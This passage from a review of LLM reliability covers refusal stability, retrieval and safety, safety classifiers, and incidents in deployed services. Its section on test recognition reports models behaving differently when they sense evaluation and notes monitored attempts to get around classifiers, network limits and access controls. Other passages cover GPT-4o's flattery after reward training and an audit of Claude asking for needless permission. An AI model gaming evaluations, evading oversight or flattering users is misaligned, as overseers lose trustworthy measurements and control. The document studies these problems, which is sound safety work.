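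If a model's average accuracy is a, its average consistency on their score must lie between (2a − 1)² and 1. That range is 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 to 1 at 99%. The objection is therefore right about consistency for models that almost never fail, but wrong for a model that fails one task in five. If the failures always occur on the same tasks, an operator can send those tasks to a person, but if they occur at random, the operator has to check everything. High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness to new wording either.

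In *Beyond accuracy*, researchers ran 12 models three times each as tools for automating assessment in medical education. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that did very well in one run failed outright in another. Some of these models were nearly 100% accurate in the runs they completed, although their overall success rate was far lower. Counting failed runs as errors would reveal part of the problem, but only if researchers ran each model more than once.

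### Instruction training, RLHF and calibration

Training a model to follow instructions can change how it fails as well as how often. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examines this in 32 early models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The researchers tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and phrased each kind of task in 15 ways. They classed each answer as correct, wrong or avoidant, where an avoidant answer declines or fails to address the question.

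The models with further training after pretraining answered more questions correctly, and their results depended less on phrasing. They also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini likewise got somewhat more questions right and far more wrong. For a user who can't check the answers, a model that gives more wrong answers may be more dangerous, even if it also gives more right ones.

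Much of the early models' avoidance was accidental. They often produced text that did not answer the question, rather than recognising that they didn't know the answer. Avoidance also rarely increased with difficulty, so even the later models did not reliably avoid the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

The study is weak evidence about RLHF. It includes nine pairs of models with the same pretraining, but the models in the six BLOOM pairs differ in whether they were fine-tuned on many tasks, without human feedback. Only the three Llama 2 pairs involve RLHF, which Meta combined with safety training. The study also predates today's reasoning models. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when allowed to, so later training does not always remove abstention.

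Zhou and colleagues cite earlier reports that RLHF ruins calibration, and point out that post-training has usually penalised answers that sound uncertain. Yet calibration improved in the newer agents, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that better post-training has reduced overconfidence. The two findings are compatible if RLHF harms calibration when raters reward confident answers but developers can correct for this. Neither study tested the same model's calibration before and after RLHF, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

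Models' internal activations may also contain information about likely failures that their stated confidence does not reflect. Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were of following an instruction. The ratings distinguished successes from failures only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 for one model and 0.52 for the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that used the models' activations scored 0.76 for both. That is still too low to rely on, but it suggests that better training could make stated confidence more useful.

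### What data quality changes

To isolate the effect of data, researchers can compare copies of one model trained on different texts. Comparing a trained copy only with the original can mislead, because fine-tuning can greatly change behaviour even when the data are clean. For this reason, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) compares models trained on junk Twitter posts with models trained on other Twitter posts.

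Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of examples for the same number of steps. One was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the other contained variations on the benchmark's own instructions, with answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Training on Alpaca slightly lowered reliable@10, while training on the targeted examples raised it above 45% within 200 steps, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain. But the two sets differed in the source of their answers as well as in their instructions. The researchers also removed only exact copies of the test prompts, so the model trained on very close variants of the test questions, and the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

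Poor pretraining data can do less harm than expected, at least to large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) added junk, either random text or documents with their words shuffled, to a pool of web text with 670 million tokens. A model with 15 million weights became worse at predicting ordinary text, however much junk was added. Sufficiently large models did as well as they had without the junk. With enough passes through the data, shuffled documents even improved their predictions, although only about 10% of the documents in the most extreme mixture were intact. The shuffled documents were new to the model and still contained information about which words occur together.

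The effect of data quality thus depended on scale, which is another interaction. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not how often they gave wrong answers. Plausible false statements are also harder to tell from normal writing than gibberish is, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to increase hallucination when they appear in training data. A large model's tolerance of shuffled words is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate misinformation.

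"Quality" means different things in different studies. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) defines it as the share of training samples without artificial noise. *Gaperon* (2025) trained English and French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights on text selected for the quality of its language. This selection generally improved the models' writing more than their benchmark scores.

The Gaperon team also found that ordinary pretraining data contain benchmark questions, and that widely used filters for high-quality text probably increase their share. A model trained on the filtered text may score higher partly because it has seen the questions, which would not make it more reliable for users.

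## Whether safety behaviour holds when conditions change

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to respond carefully to users in distress. This behaviour depends on the same weights as a model's other answers, so it too may vary with the sampling settings, the documents in the context and the length of the conversation. Even small variations can matter, because if a model declines a dangerous request 95% of the time, about one in twenty people who send it will get an answer.

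### How often a refusal changes between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights 876 harmful requests, with no added text designed to get around the models' training. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that determine the software's random choices) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

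Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows how many did so across the five runs at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

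Refusals became less consistent at higher temperatures, but the models did not comply more often overall. Full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0% of responses, though Larsen suspects that some responses at that temperature were just less coherent. In experiments on accuracy, temperature also mostly affected consistency more than average accuracy.

Many of the requests with mixed outcomes varied only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with more than one outcome fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and it is less clear that a model should refuse these. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these categories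 are rough.

Some of the changes came from the judge, Claude. At a temperature of zero, Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, yet Claude labelled the identical responses differently for 9 of those requests. Counting only responses on which Claude and a second judge agreed lowered the share of unstable requests from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models whose responses both judges had labelled. This filter may also have removed some real variation, because judges tend to disagree about borderline responses.

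An operator can make refusals more predictable by lowering the temperature, but a model that tends to comply with a particular harmful request will then comply almost every time. The results may not apply to larger commercial models, which Larsen did not test.

### How supplied documents affect refusals

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested whether retrieval from a trustworthy source makes a model safer, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. In one condition, the model answered from its own knowledge. In another, it received five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, assessed the answers.

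Eight of the 11 models behaved very differently with documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain only part of this, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets were safe according to two automated judges. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
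|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when its documents were safe. Sometimes the model had put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than it covers summarising sources, so a model may treat the same question differently when it comes with documents.

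Gemma's low rate probably reflects partly an inability to use the documents, rather than safety alone. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions that the documents could answer, while every other model refused less than 5%.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) later separated the possible causes more carefully by giving five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of the questions with no documents, 41.3% when the documents included the answer, 4.3% with documents on the same topic and 0.3% with random ones. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when they were random, so a longer context can't explain the increase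 by itself. But the low rate with random documents is only weak evidence of safe behaviour, since a model may decline only because the documents don't contain the answer.

Documents on the same topic made Qwen2.5 7B less safe than it was with no documents, and Phi-4 slightly less safe. The other three models stayed about as safe or became safer. This only partly supports the earlier finding about safe documents. The two experiments used different questions, models and judges, and some paragraphs that An and colleagues classed as safe may have contained part of an answer.

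The safety ranking of the models changed too. Qwen2.5 was the third safest of the five with no documents but the least safe when the documents contained the answer. An operator who plans to use retrieval should therefore compare models with documents in the context. All five models were more likely to give a correct harmful answer when Wikipedia supplied it, so an operator can't assume a reputable collection of documents is harmless for every question.

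### Safety in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The company did not say how often this happened.

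OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to the model that October led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. According to The Decoder, the company also found the new version more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. These figures depend on OpenAI's own tests and definition of a good response.

Anthropic's system cards, which are reports published with new models, allow a comparison between single messages and conversations. For the conversations, policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives these results:

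| Topic and setting | Single messages | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 99.3% | 69% (±9) |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 90% (±9) |
| Child safety, no system prompt | 100% | 86% (±4) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 100% | 99% (±2) |

The drop from 99.3% to 69% shows that a model can score almost perfectly on single messages and still fail in many difficult conversations. It does not prove that safety training weakens as a conversation gets longer, because a longer conversation also offers more chances to fail. If each of ten replies independently had a 96.4% chance of being appropriate, all ten would be appropriate in about 69% of conversations. The conversations also have a fuller scoring guide, while a single reply passes if it is harmless.

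Scores were much higher on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. On self-harm conversations, the four models available there scored 21 to 38 points higher than without a system prompt. The system prompt probably explains most of this difference, but not necessarily all of it, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while its score without a system prompt combines results with and without reasoning.

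Anthropic also found that wrongful refusals increased as harmful answers decreased. Across all topics, Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.3% of harmful single messages without a system prompt and 98.5% on claude.ai. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. If a service received 100,000 requests on such subjects, of which 1,000 were harmful, the claude.ai rates would mean about 22 fewer harmful answers and about 376 more wrongful refusals. Most operators would probably accept that trade, since a refusal usually does less damage than dangerous advice.

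A newer model doesn't necessarily behave better on every subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports better behaviour than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse behaviour in those about surveillance and influence operations. Results on mental health and child safety were comparable. An operator who upgrades for a general improvement could therefore see more failures on some subjects.

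### What a safety layer adds

A safety layer can stop a harmful answer even when the model fails to decline. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer before the user sees it. If either score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the text or sends it elsewhere. An operator can add or adjust such a layer without changing the model's weights. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

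A safety layer helps less when it misses the same cases as the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests, and an output classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If these errors are independent, users receive harmful answers to 0.4% of harmful requests. If the classifier instead misses half of the harmful answers this model gives, perhaps because both fail on subtle requests, the rate rises to 2%.

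The two judges in Larsen's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, show how far classifiers can differ. If Claude's labels are taken as correct, Llama labelled 940 of 2,915 fully compliant answers as refusals, a miss rate of 32%, but only 6 of 28,136 refusals as full compliance. As a filter, it would have missed many harmful answers and blocked very few acceptable ones. Claude's labels may themselves be wrong, and neither model was running as a deployed filter, so these numbers can't be applied to commercial safety layers.

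Lowering a safety classifier's blocking threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI found that its classifiers had usually underestimated the severity of the content they wrongly allowed, and it began adjusting the thresholds. Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce wrongful blocks.

Classifiers also add computation. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a classifier with 8 billion weights that reads everything a 70-billion-weight model reads and writes adds about 11%. If the model also has 8 billion weights, the classifier roughly doubles the total. An output classifier that needs the complete answer also makes the user wait longer for the first word.

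### Why a layer can fail on different requests

Developers choose a classifier's training examples and threshold with certain requests in mind. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of openly harmful requests and 60% of indirect ones. On a test in which 90% of the harmful requests are open, it catches 95% of them. In a service where only 30% are open, the same classifier catches 72%. The operational profile therefore affects the classifier's measured reliability, as it does the model's.

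A safety classifier's accuracy also depends on the form of the text it reads. Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on models' responses, which limited its accuracy when An and colleagues used it to check retrieved documents. They therefore added a second judge and counted a document as unsafe only if both judged it unsafe. Similarly, a classifier that reads one message at a time may miss a danger that is clear only from several messages together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to detect risk that emerges gradually.

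Even if a classifier's error rates stay the same, a much larger share of its blocks can be wrong when harmful requests are rare. Consider a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If half the requests in a test are harmful, about 99% of the blocked requests are harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the classifier correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks 999, so more than 90% of the blocked requests are harmless. A classifier that looks precise on a benchmark may therefore be very annoying in ordinary use.

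### When a model recognises a test

Safety evaluations predict a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it did not mention this in its output. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested will therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

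A model may recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with it and run the test again. Some models have behaved worse after this, which suggests that their original scores were somewhat too favourable. The evidence is hard to interpret because altering a model's internal activity can also affect its behaviour in other ways.

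A model that behaves more safely when it recognises a test could score much better in testing than it performs in use. Suppose a model responds safely 98% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 75% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it responds safely 96% of the time in testing but only 90.4% of the time in use, so its failure rate rises from 4% to 9.6%. Comparisons between two models, or between two system prompts, are less affected if the recognition rate is the same for both, though it may not be.

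More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes broader testing that includes longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Developers can also monitor actual use. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked contained attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. That figure includes only the attempts the monitoring detected.

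## What has been observed in deployed services

Controlled experiments show which conditions can change a model's failure rate, but not how often those conditions change in services that people use. Incidents provide some of that evidence. When a company alters a setting or introduces a bug and the answers get worse, the event is a natural experiment, which allows a comparison between conditions even though nobody arranged it for research. The comparison is most informative when the weights stayed the same, because new training then can't explain the decline. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because users may change what they ask for at the same time, and companies rarely publish failure rates.

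### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It offers the models through its own API (the interface other programs use to send requests) and the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. The bugs affected different models and platforms at different times, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

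| Bug | Dates in 2025 | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From August 5; Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Short requests went to servers set up for very long contexts |
| Corrupted probabilities | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Unlikely tokens sometimes received high probabilities |
| Compiler fault | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software could discard the most probable token |

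Misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

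These averages understate what some users experienced, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If each request is misrouted independently, about 55% of users have at least one misrouted request, and very few have more than three. If every user stays on one server, eight users have all 100 requests misrouted and the other 992 have none.

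A faulty configuration on the TPU servers corrupted the token probabilities. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault affected the step in which the software finds the most probable candidates for the next token. The candidates' probabilities are spread across many chips. Claude calculated them in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed the problem at a temperature of zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its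 engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the software loses the first, it picks the other two about 73% and 27% of the time. If the lost token was the right one, the chance of a correct choice at that step falls from 67% to zero. Ordinary rounding differences mostly matter when two tokens are almost tied, but this bug could remove a token with a large lead.

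Anthropic attributes all three problems to infrastructure alone. It does not say whether the long-context servers ran the same weights as the others, so the misrouting is somewhat weaker evidence about the serving stack than the two faults in choosing tokens.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. None of this caught the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a stray token may not affect a test score. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

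Faults that affect a small share of requests are hard to see in an average. Anthropic published the share of requests affected by misrouting but not how many of them failed, so suppose for illustration that misrouting raised the failure rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy could not detect that rise, because its standard error is about 1.3 points. With 16% affected, the rise would be 3.2 points, but a benchmark would detect it only if it ran while the share was that high and its requests went through the same routing as users' requests.

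### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that users said Claude increasingly failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The company found that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that the weights were unaffected.

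The changes were in force at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning deleted after a long pause | Word limits in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10 to 15 | No | No | No |
| April 16 to 19 | No | No | Yes |

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had performed slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, so Anthropic's choice determined how much the model reasoned for them. The company reversed the change on April 7.

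A bug caused the deletion of reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the server no longer had the conversation in its cache and would have to process all of it again. To reduce this work, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. As the model lost more of this record, it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing its earlier calculations, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

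The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce, and it occurred only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. Such sessions may be rare in testing but common in real use. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the postmortem, had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

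On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After further complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

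Removing one line while keeping the model fixed is a controlled test, so it is better evidence of cause than the complaints are. The control matters because Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the word limits, so anyone who switched to it then got new weights and a new prompt together. But the 3% comes from one evaluation that Anthropic singled out because it showed a drop. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations and each has a 5% chance of showing a false decline, at least one will do so about 64% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop. The limits may also have done more harm in real projects than on the test.

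### An outside audit of Claude Code

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected when Claude stopped too early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission recorded no violations before March 8, then averaged ten a day through the end of the month.

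The figures on reasoning are less certain than those on tool use. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that a change in February hid the model's thinking from the interface but did not affect it, so a fall in visible reasoning doesn't prove that the model reasoned less. But hiding text would not change how often Claude opened a file, so the fall from 6.6 to 2 is harder to dismiss.

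The timing only partly fits Anthropic's explanation. The lower effort setting could explain violations that began in March, but VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* notes that Laurenzo dated the decline to February. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so an early decline might come from the new weights or from something the postmortem does not cover. The audit predates the word limits, so it can't be evidence about them.

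The data come from one demanding working environment, with no comparison group that kept the old settings. They measure how Claude behaved, not how often its finished code was wrong. According to a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the report by analysing its own logs, so the findings came partly from the model under investigation.

Users may not know which model produced a response. InfoQ relays reports from Reddit that Claude Code sends some subtasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and that users can tell when this happens only from detailed logs.

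### Altered prompts and altered weights

In each of two incidents in spring 2025, a chatbot suddenly began to behave strangely. The incidents looked similar to outside observers, but the prompt caused one and training caused the other.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and reversed it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents that year in which an altered system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

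A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT became excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI traced this to training. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had looked good in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. The new prompt could reduce the effect of a fault in the weights, but OpenAI evidently did not consider that enough.

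### Different hosts of the same open weights

Many companies host the same open models and sell access to them. Comparing these hosts keeps the published weights fixed while the serving stack varies, though a host may alter the weights, for example by storing them with fewer bits, and may not tell its customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the same model can come with a different context limit, speed and interface depending on the host.

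Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such alterations from the answers alone. They collected answers to the same prompts from a host and from their own copy of the published weights, then compared the texts character by character. Their measure is

distance = (similarity within the reference answers) + (similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

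where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the distance about zero. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 within the reference set, 0.40 within the host's set and 0.30 between them. The distance is then 0.10, because the host's answers resemble one another too closely. To decide whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the researchers compared it with distances between repeated samples from the reference model.

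"Model Equality Testing" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host), covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

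A model whose output distribution has changed may still be just as reliable. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two versions' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a host left the model unchanged. In simulations with known alterations, the test typically caught about 77% of them, and the researchers used a less sensitive version on the real hosts. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this and reports that no host saw the results before publication.

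The Chinese developer Moonshot AI measured something closer to failure. Its Kimi K2 models are meant for agents, which act by writing tool calls in a strict format, and a call with a missing or misplaced field usually fails. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host and checked two things: whether the calls had a valid format, and whether the host's model chose to use a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service did. The agreement score is

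F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. These are some of the results for one version of the model in November 2025:

| Service | Responses with tool calls | Valid format | Agreement with the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
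| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 100% | About 84% between its own runs |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Together's version used tools at about the right times but often broke the format. Groq's always followed the format but differed more often from the official version in when it used a tool. Nebius's made only half as many calls as the official version, which the percentage of valid calls does not show.

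Several causes are plausible. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang produced valid calls only 76% and 73% of the time in Moonshot's test. Four hosts scored between 72% and 73%, so they may have run similar software without a feature that forces the output into the required format. The vLLM project's investigation recommends newer chat templates, which turn messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd benchmark results for a later Kimi model came from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between hosts remained widespread.

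Moonshot sells access to Kimi and has used these tests to promote its service, as in its 2025 notice on Kimi K2 Thinking. It also treats its own service as the standard, although a host whose results differ on when to use a tool is not always wrong. The format check is less open to this objection because a program can verify it, but a correctly formatted call may still do the wrong thing.

### Newer audits of hosts

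Independent audits have also found large differences. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics test 32 times on each of several hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025) called some of the differences between hosts surprising. Durner, a blogger, reports that Amazon Bedrock's version scored 6.3 points below the leading host's on GPQA.

A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with its own reference copy of each model, run at the developer's recommended precision. Its three tests cover tool calling, hard academic questions and long documents. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on output length scored half the reference or less on the academic questions, because the limit cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.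 Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference, so a large loss is avoidable.

The overall score is the average of a host's results on the three tests, each as a percentage of the reference result. This average can hide a serious weakness. For example, a host that matches the reference on two tests but scores 22% on tool calling, where the reference scores 37%, would still get about 86% overall.

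In autumn 2026, ten of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored at least 97% of the reference. The lowest were Google Vertex at 78% and Together at 81%. Amazon Bedrock, which had trailed in 2025, scored 104%, though a score above 100% may reflect chance. The two years' tests differ, so the scores don't measure Amazon's improvement, but they suggest that an old audit is a poor guide to a host's current service.

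A host can be accurate when it answers and still be unreliable. DeepInfra scored 98% of the reference, but nearly a third of requests in the company's speed tests apparently ended in an error, a timeout or a rate-limit refusal.

Each reference is one particular serving stack, and Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists its hardware, software and settings. The percentages therefore measure how closely a host matches a careful installation, not how well the weights could perform under the best possible conditions.

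### The same model through an API and a chat window

Most published benchmark scores come from APIs, while most people use a chat website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks and asked each question five times. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory and sent matching requests within seconds of each other. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to use it.

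Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, but some gaps were much larger. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat interface on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface.

The rankings often changed as well. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat interface. Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and chat rankings was 0.52. Rankings matched least where scores were close together, as they are among many leading models.

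Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat interface but hardly affected the accuracy gap. Across five of the systems, the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was 6.5 points before and 6.4 after. On two benchmarks, changing the temperature or top-p made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the reasoning setting made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons.

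The cause therefore remains unknown. The published system prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and other parts of the chat service may alter requests or answers. The companies also don't reveal exactly which weights the chat interface uses, so some of the gap may come from a different model. Whatever the cause, an API score may not reflect how the chat product performs for users.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

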